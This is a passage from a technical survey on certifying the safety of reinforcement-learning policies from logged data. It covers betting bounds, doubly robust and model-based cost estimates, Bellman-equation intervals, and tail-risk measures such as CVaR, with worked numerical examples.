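Here v̂ is the self-normalized estimate, and ε depends on how much the estimate could change if one logged action were redrawn. The factor B corrects for bias and is 1 when the two policies are the same, falling as they differ more. The analyst finds ε and B by simulating fresh actions from the behavior policy, which requires knowing its action probabilities in every logged state but nothing about how rewards arise. The proof assumes that exactly one action in each state earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, which fits classification problems but few problems involving harm.

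Converting the cost C into a reward 1 − C adds no noise to this estimate, since the self-normalized average of 1 − C is exactly 1 minus the self-normalized average of C. But the factor B then multiplies a number close to 1, so if B is 0.95, the upper bound on cost is above 0.05 even if no logged decision had any cost.

### Betting against the policy being unsafe

The newest bounds come from a game. The analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the cost is below d. After each episode, the wealth is multiplied by

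1 + λ(d − X_i)

The stake λ must be set before seeing the episode and be at most 1/(b − d), so that the wealth can never become negative. If the true cost is d or more, the factor by which each episode multiplies the wealth averages at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the analyst certifies the policy once the wealth reaches 20.

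In the running example at T = 5, the best constant stake is about 0.0375. An episode without a cost raises the wealth by 0.19%, and a costly episode with five As cuts it by 71%. On balance the wealth grows by about 0.08% per episode, so it takes roughly 3,800 episodes to reach 20. The direct empirical Bernstein bound needs 9,800. At T = 10 the two methods need about 59,000 and 164,000 episodes, both far more than the log contains. An analyst has to learn a good stake along the way, so reaching 20 would take somewhat more episodes in practice.

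Because the guarantee covers the wealth at every point in time, the analyst can check the wealth after each episode and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Statisticians call bounds that allow this anytime-valid. An ordinary bound gets a new chance to fail at each check, and Bourigault and Bourigault warn that their certificate doesn't allow repeated checking. If the log is already complete, the analyst can use the final wealth. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives an explicit version that averages the wealth over a fixed set of stakes and uses the largest value that the bets reject as its lower bound. It describes this bound as often tighter than empirical Bernstein for skewed data such as weighted returns.

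*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied betting to off-policy evaluation for single decisions. Its intervals are valid at any time and for any sample size, but it gives no theory of their width. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) discusses a version that doesn't require knowing the largest weight. Its upper bound uses the weighted complement, w(1 − R) for a reward R between 0 and 1. For cost, the factor becomes 1 + λ(w_i(1 − C_i) − (1 − d)), which stays positive for any λ below 1/(1 − d), however large the weights. This version has the same drawback as before, and at T = 5 it needs roughly 70,000 episodes.

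Wang extends the approach to episodes with many decisions and looks for the best possible bet. Besides betting on the outcome, the analyst can place fair bets on the logged actions, because the behavior policy's probabilities are known. These side bets earn nothing on average in any environment, but they can offset losses on bad outcomes, which allows a larger stake. The direct and complement bets differ by exactly one such side bet, λ(w_i − 1), which the direct version omits and the complement version makes as large as the main stake. In the example at T = 5, the best side bet is only a few percent of the main stake, which is why the complement does so badly there.

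On small memory problems, Wang's method certified an improvement over the logging policy using a median number of episodes that was 1.13 to 1.43 times a proven lower limit for any sound method. The truncated bound, empirical Bernstein and logarithmic smoothing needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as Wang's method or failed to certify, partly because these older bounds had to divide δ among repeated looks at the data. Betting methods that reduce each episode to one number came much closer to Wang's method, but needed up to 4.1 times as many episodes on a standard problem with a hidden state.

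Wang also proves that the lower limit on the number of episodes is the same for importance sampling as for any other estimator that adds a fair correction for the logged actions. A better estimator can bring a certificate closer to that limit, but only new data or further assumptions about the environment can lower the limit itself.

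## Doubly robust and model-based estimates of cost

An analyst can get a much smaller margin by assuming that the log is enough to learn how the environment responds to actions. For a model-based estimate, the analyst uses the log to fit the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each state and action) and the average cost of each state and action, then simulates many episodes under the target policy and averages their costs. This avoids importance weights, so no product of ratios inflates the variance.

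In the running example, an analyst who assumes that actions don't affect the cost has to fit only one number, the share of costly episodes. The standard error is then 0.0014 at every horizon, compared with 0.20 for importance sampling at T = 20. But the smaller error comes entirely from the assumption, and if the assumption is false, more data will not correct the estimate.

### How small errors add up

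Suppose that at every step the model's probability for any event involving the next state and cost is off by at most ε. Then one can pair real and simulated episodes so that they stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If the total cost lies between 0 and 1, the error in J_C is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, this bound is 0.18, more than three times the limit of 0.05. To keep the bound below 0.03, the gap between the true cost and the limit, ε must be at most about 0.0015.

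Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. When every step can carry a cost, an early error affects all the later costs, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that the usual bounds overestimate how errors compound and become vacuous when γ is close to 1. They also prove a version that cannot be improved.

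Errors can grow faster when the state is a quantity such as position or blood sugar. For systems without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the error in the state after t steps by ε(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)), where ε is the one-step error and L measures how much the system and policy together amplify a small difference in state. After 20 steps the bound is about 9ε if L = 0.9 and 57ε if L = 1.1. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that in practice the one-step error itself is often the problem. For example, a model of raw pixels can produce images that the real system never would, and there is little theory about what the model predicts from there.

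### Why rare costs tend to vanish

The simplest model sets the probability of each outcome to its share in the log, so an outcome that never occurred gets probability zero. Suppose we change the running example so that at T = 20 harm occurs with probability 0.1 in episodes with at least 18 As, and never otherwise. The target policy produces such episodes 68% of the time, so its cost is 0.068, which is above the limit. But a log of 10,000 episodes contains about two such episodes, and about four logs in five contain no harm. A model fitted to one of those logs predicts a cost of zero.

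Models that generalize across states have a similar problem. If 2% of episodes are costly, always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 0.02, and predicting the correct rate gives 0.0196. Predicting the rare cost correctly therefore reduces the fitting error very little.

The model also needs a default for states and actions missing from the log. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) assume in their mountain car test that the car stays where it is. The car loses a point for every step before it reaches the top, so this default makes the policy look worse than it is. If the cost is a rare injury, staying in place is harmless, so the same default makes the policy look safer than it is. A cautious default would assign the maximum cost to anything missing from the log.

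Hanna and colleagues distinguish this bias from a second one, which arises when no model of the chosen type matches the real dynamics. The second bias remains no matter how large the log is. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this second bias is hard to measure from data and conclude that purely model-based estimates are not trustworthy for evaluation.

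### The doubly robust recursion

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it with the logged data. Statisticians developed the idea, others applied it to single decisions, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences.

Let Q̂(s,a) be the model's prediction of the cost still to come if the decision-maker takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s,a) over the target policy's actions. Per-decision importance sampling can be computed backward from the end of an episode, starting from D_{T+1} = 0:

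D_t = ρ_t (c_t + D_{t+1})

The estimate for the episode is D_1. Each step is now like a single decision with outcome c_t + D_{t+1}. Jiang and Li subtract the model's prediction of that outcome inside the brackets and add back its average under the target policy:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (c_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t))

ρ_t Q̂(s_t,a_t) averages to V̂(s_t) over the behavior policy's actions, so the two new terms cancel on average, however bad the model is. If the model is good, the number in brackets is small, and a large weight distorts the estimate less. The analyst has to fit the model on different episodes from those being averaged, because a model fitted to an outcome predicts it too well, which makes the correction too small. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li fit a model on each half of the log, use it to evaluate the other half, and average the two results.

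Here is a one-decision case. The behavior policy picks A and B equally often, while the target policy picks A with probability 0.9. Harm follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.11, so the target policy's cost is 0.02. Suppose the model learned 0 for A, because it missed the rare harm, and 0.08 for B. Its own estimate is V̂ = 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, well below the true cost. The doubly robust values are:

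| Logged action | Harm | Probability in the log | Doubly robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.495 | 0.008 + 1.8 × (0 − 0) = 0.008 |
| A | yes | 0.005 | 0.008 + 1.8 × (1 − 0) = 1.808 |
| B | no | 0.445 | 0.008 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.08) = −0.008 |
| B | yes | 0.055 | 0.008 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.192 |

The values average to 0.02, the correct cost.

Now suppose that the analyst doesn't know the behavior policy and wrongly thinks it picks A with probability 0.6. The weights become 1.5 and 0.25 instead of 1.8 and 0.2. If the model is right, the corrections average to zero and the estimate is still 0.02. If the model is the faulty one above, the estimate averages 0.01925. For a single decision, with ŵ the weight used and w the correct one, the bias is the average over logged actions of

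(ŵ − w) × (Q − Q̂)

The bias is therefore zero if either the weights or the model is right, which is why the estimate is called doubly robust. Here the bias is 0.00075, compared with 0.012 for the model alone and 0.00125 for the weights alone. But the weights and the model both tend to have large errors for an action that rarely appears in the log, because the analyst has few records for estimating its probability or cost.

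When the behavior policy is known, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, so the model only affects variance. Jiang and Li prove that a better model reduces only the variance from the choice of actions, not the variance from chance in costs and next states. If A always cost 0.01 and B always cost 0.11, a correct model would remove all the variance. When harm is rare, a model helps very little. In the running example, even a perfect model lowers the variance by only about 2%, and the standard error at T = 20 is still 0.20. Jiang and Li also prove that without the Markov property, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model.

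### Jiang and Li's experiments

Jiang and Li tested the estimator on three problems, with target policies at several distances from the behavior policy. In mountain car, with 100 decisions per episode and 5,000 logged episodes, it was more accurate than ordinary and weighted importance sampling for all four target policies. In a sailing problem, weighted importance sampling was as accurate for two of the four. The third problem used a simulator fitted to records of emails asking for donations, with 22 steps per episode. A variant that also relies on the model's dynamics was the most accurate throughout this test, but those dynamics were nearly perfect because Jiang and Li had fitted the model the same way as the simulator.

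They also used the estimator to choose policies in mountain car. They built 40 candidates by training on different shares of the data and mixing the result with the behavior policy in different proportions. For each candidate they computed a lower bound on its reward, the estimate minus C standard errors. They chose the candidate with the highest bound, or kept the behavior policy if no bound exceeded that policy's value. The doubly robust version improved on the behavior policy far more than importance sampling did, because importance sampling rarely allowed them to accept a policy very different from the behavior policy.

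Most of the candidates were good, so both methods did best with no safety margin (C = 0). To test safety, Jiang and Li repeated the experiment with candidates trained to do as badly as possible. Both methods became less safe as C shrank, and with 5,000 episodes the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance sampling at the same C. These results are evidence only of relative safety, because the bounds assume normally distributed averages and the highest of 40 bounds is too high more often than any single one.

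### Weighted and blended versions

*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) proposes a weighted doubly robust estimate, which divides each step's weights by their sum over all logged episodes. This reduces the variance but, as with self-normalized importance sampling, biases the estimate toward the behavior policy's performance when the log is small. Hanna and colleagues argue that this bias is harmless when testing whether the target policy beats the behavior policy, since it doesn't make the target look better than the behavior policy, but their argument doesn't apply to an absolute cost limit.

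The same paper introduces MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining), which uses importance weights for the first j decisions of an episode and the model for the rest. A small j gives less variance and more bias. MAGIC computes the estimate for several values of j and takes a weighted average, choosing the proportions that minimize the estimated mean squared error. It estimates the bias of each version as that version's distance from a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. With few episodes, that interval is wide, so MAGIC estimates the model's bias as small or zero. This is reasonable for minimizing mean squared error, but the model is also most likely to have missed a rare harm when the log is short.

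Thomas and Brunskill built small problems to show where each method fails. When the model could not represent the environment, the error of the model-based estimate stopped shrinking as data grew, while that of the weighted doubly robust estimate kept falling. When the model was accurate, the model-based estimate was the more accurate of the two. In a problem where only the early part of each episode had hidden information, MAGIC was the most accurate method because it used weights for that part and the model afterwards.

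### What the Markov property adds

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derive the efficiency bound, which is the smallest error that a well-behaved estimator can reach as the log grows. If the next state may depend on the entire past, n times the mean squared error cannot fall below

Var[V(s_1)] + Σ_t E[ (ρ_1…ρ_t)² × Var(c_t + V(s_{t+1}) | history) ]

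Here V(s) is the true cost still to come from state s. The bound generally grows exponentially with T. If the process is Markov, the density ratio at step t replaces the product ρ_1…ρ_t, and the bound grows at most as (T + 1)² when the ratios are bounded. The density ratio varies much less than the product because it is the product's average over all histories that lead to the same state and action.

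If the running example has a single state, the Markov property implies that the final cost can depend only on the last action. The efficiency bound is then 1.64 × 0.0196 ≈ 0.032 at every horizon, or a standard error of 0.0018 with 10,000 episodes.

Density ratios depend on how the environment moves between states, so the analyst has to estimate them even when she knows all the action probabilities. Kallus and Uehara's estimator is doubly robust in the density ratio and Q̂. It reaches the efficiency bound if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, for instance if each shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). This result is asymptotic, so it doesn't provide a margin for a particular log. Their finite-sample result, for the version that doesn't assume the Markov property, contains unspecified constants and terms that grow exponentially with T.

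### Exact certificates

The doubly robust estimate can support an exact certificate if the analyst knows the action probabilities and fits the model on separate episodes. The values D_1 from different episodes are then independent with mean J_C(π_e), so Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality both apply. The analyst can also split the log in half, use the model fitted on each half to evaluate the other, bound each half at δ/2, and average the two bounds.

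When harm is rare, the doubly robust estimate gains almost nothing. In the running example at T = 5, a perfect model lowers the empirical Bernstein bound only from 0.0495 to 0.0494, because the range of the values is still the largest weight. The values can also be negative, so they would have to be shifted before truncation.

A purely model-based certificate can also be exact when there are few states and the log records them fully. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) writes the model's error as a sum of one-step errors. It bounds the error in the average reward for each combination of step, state and action by √(ln(TSAn/δ)/m), where T, S, A and n are the numbers of steps, states, actions and episodes, and m is how often the log contains that combination. With T = 20, S = 10, A = 2, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and m = 500, the bound is 0.19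 for a single step, nearly four times the limit for the whole episode.

### Intervals from resampling

Hanna and colleagues give up the exact guarantee to get tighter bounds. They bootstrap whole episodes and propose two methods. The first fits a model to each resampled log and simulates the target policy in it. The second computes the weighted doubly robust estimate on each resampled log, using a single model fitted to all the data. On mountain car and a problem with cliffs, both methods gave tighter 95% lower bounds on reward than resampled importance sampling, and their error rates were about 5% or less except with very few episodes. When the model was of the wrong type, the purely model-based bound converged to a value that was too low. Underestimating reward is safe, but Hanna and colleagues warn that a wrong model could just as easily overestimate it. They derive a bound on the model's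 bias, but it scales with the largest possible return and is too loose to use as a correction.

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit one model by counting transitions, use it to generate new logs under the behavior policy, and repeat the evaluation on each one. Because the method needs only individual transitions, it can use incomplete episodes. Their point estimate is equivalent to fitted Q evaluation, which learns Q̂ without simulating episodes. They prove that the coverage of their confidence interval approaches the stated level as the log grows, provided the log can contain every state and action the target policy reaches.

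The table shows how often their 95% intervals contained the true value when the target policy differed from the behavior policy. One problem has two states, and the other is a grid with a cliff and a 50-point penalty for falling. Each figure comes from 100 simulated logs.

| Logged episodes | Two states, model-based | Cliff, model-based | Cliff, resampled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
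| 100 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On the cliff problem, which is closer to a rare harm, the model-based intervals missed the true value 28% of the time with 50 episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two policies. With 100 episodes, the model-based 95% intervals were wider on average than those from resampled episodes (96 points against 67) and still contained the true value less often, although they describe the method's intervals as much shorter. These coverage figures count misses in both directions, but a cost certificate fails only when the true cost is above the bound.

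I suspect that missing transitions explain part of the shortfall, since a fall that is absent from the log has probability zero in the model and in every log generated from it. The modified running example, where the true cost is 0.068, is an extreme case. Four logs out of five contain no harm, so every log resampled or regenerated from them also contains none, the upper bound on cost is exactly zero, and the policy passes. On the same logs, the empirical Bernstein bound is about 110 because it allows for large weights that the log does not contain, so the result is No Solution Found.

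## Confidence intervals built from the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation breaks the cost of a long episode into single steps. The cost still to come equals the cost of the next step plus the cost still to come after that. For an action a in state s,

Q(s,a) = E[c + γV(s')]

Here Q(s,a) is the true cost to go, which the doubly robust estimate's Q̂ approximates, c is the cost of the step, and s' is the next state. V(s') is the average of Q(s',a') over the target policy's actions. When costs are summed over a fixed horizon, γ is 1 and Q also depends on the time step. The target policy's expected cost is the average of V over the starting states.

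An analyst can therefore estimate J_C from individual logged transitions (a state, an action, a cost and the next state), without multiplying ratios over an episode. The equation requires the Markov property, because Q depends on the past only through s and a.

### A loop of regressions

Fitted Q evaluation solves the equation by repeated regression. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, set it out for costs. The analyst starts with any guess Q_0. In round k, she computes a value for every logged transition,

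y = c + γQ_{k−1}(s', π_e(s'))

and fits a function Q_k that predicts y from s and a. If Q_0 is zero, Q_1 predicts the cost of one step, Q_2 the cost of two steps, and so on. After K rounds, she averages Q_K over the starting states. She never needs the behavior policy's action probabilities.

In the single-state version of the running example, the regression for the last step estimates a cost of about 0.02 for each action, and the earlier rounds carry that estimate back to the start. The standard error matches the efficiency bound, so at T = 20 the 95% upper bound is about 0.023 under a normal approximation.

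Le and colleagues used about 1,500 episodes from a simulated car-racing game, where the state is a raw image, to estimate the cost of breaking driving constraints. Fitted Q evaluation was much more accurate than per-decision importance sampling and two doubly robust estimators. On a small grid where an agent had to avoid holes, it was about as accurate as the doubly robust estimators.

They also bound the error. After many rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

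√γ / (1−γ)^1.5 × √β × (2e + ε)

Here ε shrinks as the log grows, and β measures how much the states that any policy could reach may differ from those in the log. The term e measures how badly the chosen function class can fail to represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The horizon no longer appears in an exponent, but e does not shrink with more data. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, an e of 0.001 allows an error of about 2 in a total cost that can reach 100 if each step costs at most 1.

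In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) build an interval around the estimate by resampling whole episodes with replacement and rerunning the regressions on each resampled log. Resampling single transitions ignores the dependence within an episode, and it gave a badly wrong estimate of the error distribution on a grid with a cliff. For functions that are linear in a fixed set of features, they prove that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the log grows.

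On the cliff problem, Hao and colleagues' 90% intervals were nearly as narrow as ideal ones computed from the true error distribution. With only 10 episodes the intervals were too narrow, and they recommend using more than 50.

### One weight for each state and action

The analyst can also work with visits instead of costs, by estimating the density ratio that replaces the product of ratios in a Markov problem. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, write it as

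w(s) × π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where w(s) is how much more often the target policy visits s than the logged data do.

They illustrate this with states arranged in a circle. Suppose the behavior policy steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and the target policy steps counterclockwise with probability 0.9. In the long run both visit every state equally often, so w is 1 everywhere and only the ratio for the current step remains. The square of that ratio averages 8.1, while the square of the product of the ratios over 20 steps averages about 10^18.

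The analyst usually doesn't know w, but she can test a guess. In the long run, the target policy's visits to a state must equal the flow of visits into it. For the true w and any function f of the state, this expression therefore averages to zero over the log:

[w(s) π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − w(s')] × f(s')

The method chooses w to minimize the largest violation over a class of test functions f. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost equals the violation when f is V, the target policy's true cost to go. If the class contains V, the largest violation therefore bounds the error even when w is wrong. In a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, the method was nearly as accurate as running the target policy. It also improved as episodes got longer, while importance sampling got worse.

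Density ratios help only when different histories lead to the same state. In the modified running example, harm is possible only after at least 18 As in 20 decisions, so the state must include the number of As so far. Every sequence with k As has the importance weight 1.8^k × 0.2^(20−k), which is also the density ratio for ending with k As. The average of its square is still 19,800, so the density ratio offers no improvement.

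### Two linear programs and an interval

Methods known as DICE (distribution correction estimation) derive density ratios from a pair of linear programs, which minimize or maximize a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, start from this pair. For costs, the first program is

minimize (1−γ) × the average of Q(s_0,a_0), subject to Q(s,a) ≥ c(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a')] for every s and a

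Repeatedly substituting the constraint into itself shows that any Q satisfying it is at least the true cost-to-go. The smallest such Q is the true cost-to-go, and the optimal value is (1−γ)J_C.

The second program chooses m(s,a), the discounted share of time that the target policy spends in each state and action:

maximize Σ m(s,a)c(s,a), subject to m(s',a') = (1−γ)p_0(s',a') + γ × the flow from m into (s',a')

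Here p_0 is the distribution of the first state and action. Only the target policy's true shares satisfy the constraint, so the maximum is again (1−γ)J_C. Writing m as a density ratio ζ times the shares in the log combines the two programs into one expression:

L(Q,ζ) = (1−γ) × average of Q(s_0,a_0) + log average of ζ(s,a) × [c + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

Both averages can be estimated from data by drawing a' from the target policy, without using the behavior policy's probabilities. The formula gives the right cost if either Q or ζ is correct, whatever the other is, because a correct Q makes the bracket average to zero and a correct ζ makes the Q terms cancel. This is the double robustness of Kallus and Uehara's estimator in another form.

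Dai and colleagues get an interval by reweighting the logged transitions in the average. They consider every set of weights within a distance ξ/n of equal weighting, where n is now the number of transitions, and report the smallest and largest costs that these weights imply. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the value that a squared standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The interval takes two optimizations instead of the many reruns of a bootstrap, and its coverage approaches 95% as the log grows. They also prove a result for finite logs, but it is more conservative, and they use the large-sample version in their experiments. As with the bootstrap, the upper bound is zero if the log contains no harm.

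When there are too many states for separate constraints, the method enforces them only on average, for a chosen set of features. Relaxing the constraints this way can only raise the maximum, and Dai and colleagues bound the increase by twice the largest error in the best approximation of Q from those features. For a cost, an overestimate is cautious, but this protection requires that ζ can take any nonnegative value. In large problems, ζ is also restricted to a limited class, such as neural networks.

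Their analysis of the interval assumes that the approximation error is zero. In a test with a simulated robot arm, they compared the interval with the median estimate from many neural networks trained on the log, rather than with the target policy's true value. This test can't detect an error that all the networks share.

### Every cost function that fits the data

A third approach keeps every candidate Q that is consistent with the log and reports the largest and smallest costs among them. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, need a measure of how badly a candidate violates the Bellman equation. For one transition, the observed gap is

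g = c + γV(s') − Q(s,a)

with V computed from the candidate Q. The square of g is a poor measure, because chance in the next state makes it positive even for the true Q. They therefore multiply the gaps of two different transitions and average over pairs, with more weight on pairs that have similar states and actions. The chance parts of independent transitions cancel, and with suitable weights the expected result is zero only for the true Q.

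A Hoeffding inequality then gives a threshold that the true Q stays below with probability at least 1 − δ. The upper bound on cost is the largest starting cost among the functions in the class that also stay below the threshold. If the class contains the true Q, the bound falls below the true cost with probability at most δ for a log of any size, once the analyst accounts for randomness in the starting states. The analyst doesn't need to know the behavior policy.

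In tests on two simulated control problems, the intervals became narrower with fewer features. Feng and colleagues explain that using fewer features restricts Q to a smaller set of functions, which is also more likely to exclude the true Q. So a narrow interval may result as much from a strong assumption about Q as from good data.

Jiang and Huang (2020) also report extremes over a class, in what they call a minimax interval. At the true Q, L(Q,ζ) equals the true cost for any ζ. So if the class contains the true Q, the true cost lies between the smallest and largest values of L over the class, and the analyst can look for a ζ that brings them close together. As Feng and colleagues note, this interval doesn't account for sampling error, so it needs a separate margin before it can support a certificate.

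### When the class is wrong

All of these methods avoid the curse of horizon by assuming something about a class of functions. A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Every patient starts in a steady state, and the doctor chooses once between action A, which leads to a low state, and action B, which leads back to the steady state. Harm then occurs with probability 0.1 in the low state and 0.01 in the steady state. The behavior policy chooses A a tenth of the time and the target policy nine-tenths of the time, so their expected costs are 0.019 and 0.091. The cost limit is 0.05, and the log has 10,000 episodes.

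Suppose every function in the analyst's class gives both states the same cost to go, perhaps because her features leave out what distinguishes them. The table shows typical results, with upper bounds from a normal approximation.

| Method | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation, one value for both states | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, a value for each state | 0.091 | 0.105 |
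| Importance sampling | 0.091 | 0.106 |

The wrong class gives the narrowest interval, and the policy passes even though its cost is almost twice the limit. The regression has returned the behavior policy's cost. With a million episodes the false bound is 0.0192, so more data makes the bound look more precise without correcting it.

Other methods fail differently with the same class. For a large log, CoinDICE's estimate is 0.10, above the true cost, if ζ is unrestricted, but 0.019 if ζ must be the same in both states. The kernel method's threshold is loose, so at 10,000 episodes its upper bound is about 0.23 and it correctly returns No Solution Found, but only because the log is short. With ten million episodes the bound falls to 0.048 and the unsafe policy passes. The log would need more than two billion episodes before no function in the class met the threshold, which would reveal the mistake.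 The kernel method's figures use the threshold for δ = 0.05 on the step where harm occurs, with a kernel that compares only transitions from the same state. The minimax interval can shrink to a single point at 0.019, because with ζ equal to 1 on the last step, every function in the class gives that value.

### When the class is right but the log is not enough

Hao and colleagues cite a lower bound by Wang, Foster and Kakade showing that it is not enough for the class to contain the true Q, even for linear functions. Another two-state example gives the intuition.

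Patients start on a ward and go home after one step, at no cost. At home, each step has the same unknown cost, forever. The log records only the step from ward to home. With γ = 0.99, the cost to go from the ward is 0.99 times the cost to go from home, so the analyst uses the class Q(ward) = θ and Q(home) = θ/0.99. This class contains the true Q whatever happens at home, and it has only one unknown number. But the Bellman equation for the logged step is

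θ = 0 + 0.99 × θ/0.99

which holds for every θ, so a log of any length is uninformative. Fitted Q evaluation returns whatever guess it started with, and so does every bootstrap rerun. If the starting guess is zero, the interval is a single point at zero cost.

To rule this out, Hao and colleagues assume completeness, which means that putting any function from the class into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives another function in the class. The ward example violates this, since a wrong θ gives values for ward and home that are not in the ratio 0.99. Completeness is a much stronger assumption than the class containing the true Q. Adding functions to a class can break completeness, because the right-hand side computed from each new function must also be in the class.

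Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how much data the linear case needs without completeness. They study a method that solves the Bellman equation directly for the weights on the features, instead of looping through regressions. For a large enough log, its error is at most about

V_max/(1−γ) × √(C ln(1/δ)/n)

Here V_max is the largest possible total cost, and C measures how well the log covers the states and actions the target policy visits. If every state and action has its own feature, C is the average squared density ratio, which plays the same role as the average squared importance weight. In the steady-and-low example C is 8.1, so 10,000 logged episodes give about as much information as 1,200 episodes of the target policy.

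In general, C depends on the features that a simplified model of the environment predicts under the target policy, not on where the policy actually goes. The model predicts the next features as a linear function of the current ones. If the class is complete, these predictions are exact on average and C reflects the target policy's real visits. Otherwise the predicted features can grow from step to step, and C can be very large or infinite even when the log contains every feature. In the ward example, the predicted feature grows by a factor of 1/0.99 per step, which exactly cancels the discount, so C is infinite.

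Le and colleagues impose a stricter condition on the log, that β is finite. They describe a problem called the combination lock, in which β can become arbitrarily large and fitted Q evaluation needs exponentially many samples. The analyst can check some of these conditions from data. One version of Amortila and colleagues' bound estimates C from the log, so poor coverage produces a wide margin, but it still assumes that the true Q is linear in the features. Le and colleagues note that one generally cannot estimate from data how far a class falls short of completeness, and their guarantee for policies learned under a cost limit assumes that the shortfall is zero. A certificate based on any of these intervals must also make that assumption.

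## Bounding bad outcomes rather than the average cost

A certificate on J_C limits the average cost per episode, but very different policies can have the same average. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the other 1%, while another has a cost of 20 in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 20, so both meet a limit of 25. If a cost of 20 represents a headache and 2,000 a fatal overdose, few doctors would consider the two policies equally safe.

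### Measures of the tail

Let C be the total cost of an episode under the target policy. Its cumulative distribution function is F(x) = Pr(C ≤ x), the share of episodes that cost at most x. For the first policy, F is 0.99 from 0 up to 2,000, where it jumps to 1. Several measures follow from F:

- The exceedance probability is 1 − F(x), the share of episodes that cost more than x.
- The quantile at level u, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ u.
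- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

If an episode can cost at most C_max, the CVaR is

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ min(α, 1 − F(x)) dx, integrated from 0 to C_max

| Measure | Costs 0 or 2,000 | Always costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 20 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0.01 | 0 |
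| 95% quantile | 0 | 20 |
| 99.5% quantile | 2,000 | 20 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Variance | 39,600 | 0 |

The dangerous policy looks better than the steady one at the 95% quantile, because its disasters all lie beyond that quantile. Variance distinguishes the two policies, but it also penalizes a policy for episodes with unusually low cost.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) calls a policy tail-safe if the CVaR of its worst 10% of episodes is within the same budget as the mean. With a budget of 25, the first policy fails because its CVaR is eight times the limit. It would pass only if at most one episode in 800 had the 2,000 cost. The paper estimates CVaR by running each policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs. For the first policy, more than a third of such samples would contain no episode with the 2,000 cost, so the estimate would be zero.

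### Reweighting the whole distribution

The usual weighted costs w_iC_i have the right average, but their distribution is not the distribution of costs under the target policy. A weighted cost of 200 could come from an episode that cost 100 and has weight 2. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead apply the weight to the count of episodes:

F̂(x) = (1/n) × (sum of w_i over the episodes with C_i ≤ x)

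This works because F(x) is the average of a variable that is 1 if the episode costs at most x and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased at every x and converges to F uniformly in x as the log grows. It requires the same assumptions as ordinary importance sampling. Because the weights can sum to more than n, F̂ can exceed 1.

An analyst can also estimate the exceedance probability directly, by adding up the weights of the episodes with C_i > x. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this estimate has a much lower variance in the upper tail. For the two policies of the running example, with T = 5 and 10,000 logged episodes, if each episode costs 2,000 with probability 0.01 whatever the actions, the standard error of 1 − F̂(0) is 0.033, over three times the probability being estimated. The direct estimate has a standard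 error of 0.0034, because the weights of the 99% of episodes without a cost no longer add noise.

### One band for every measure

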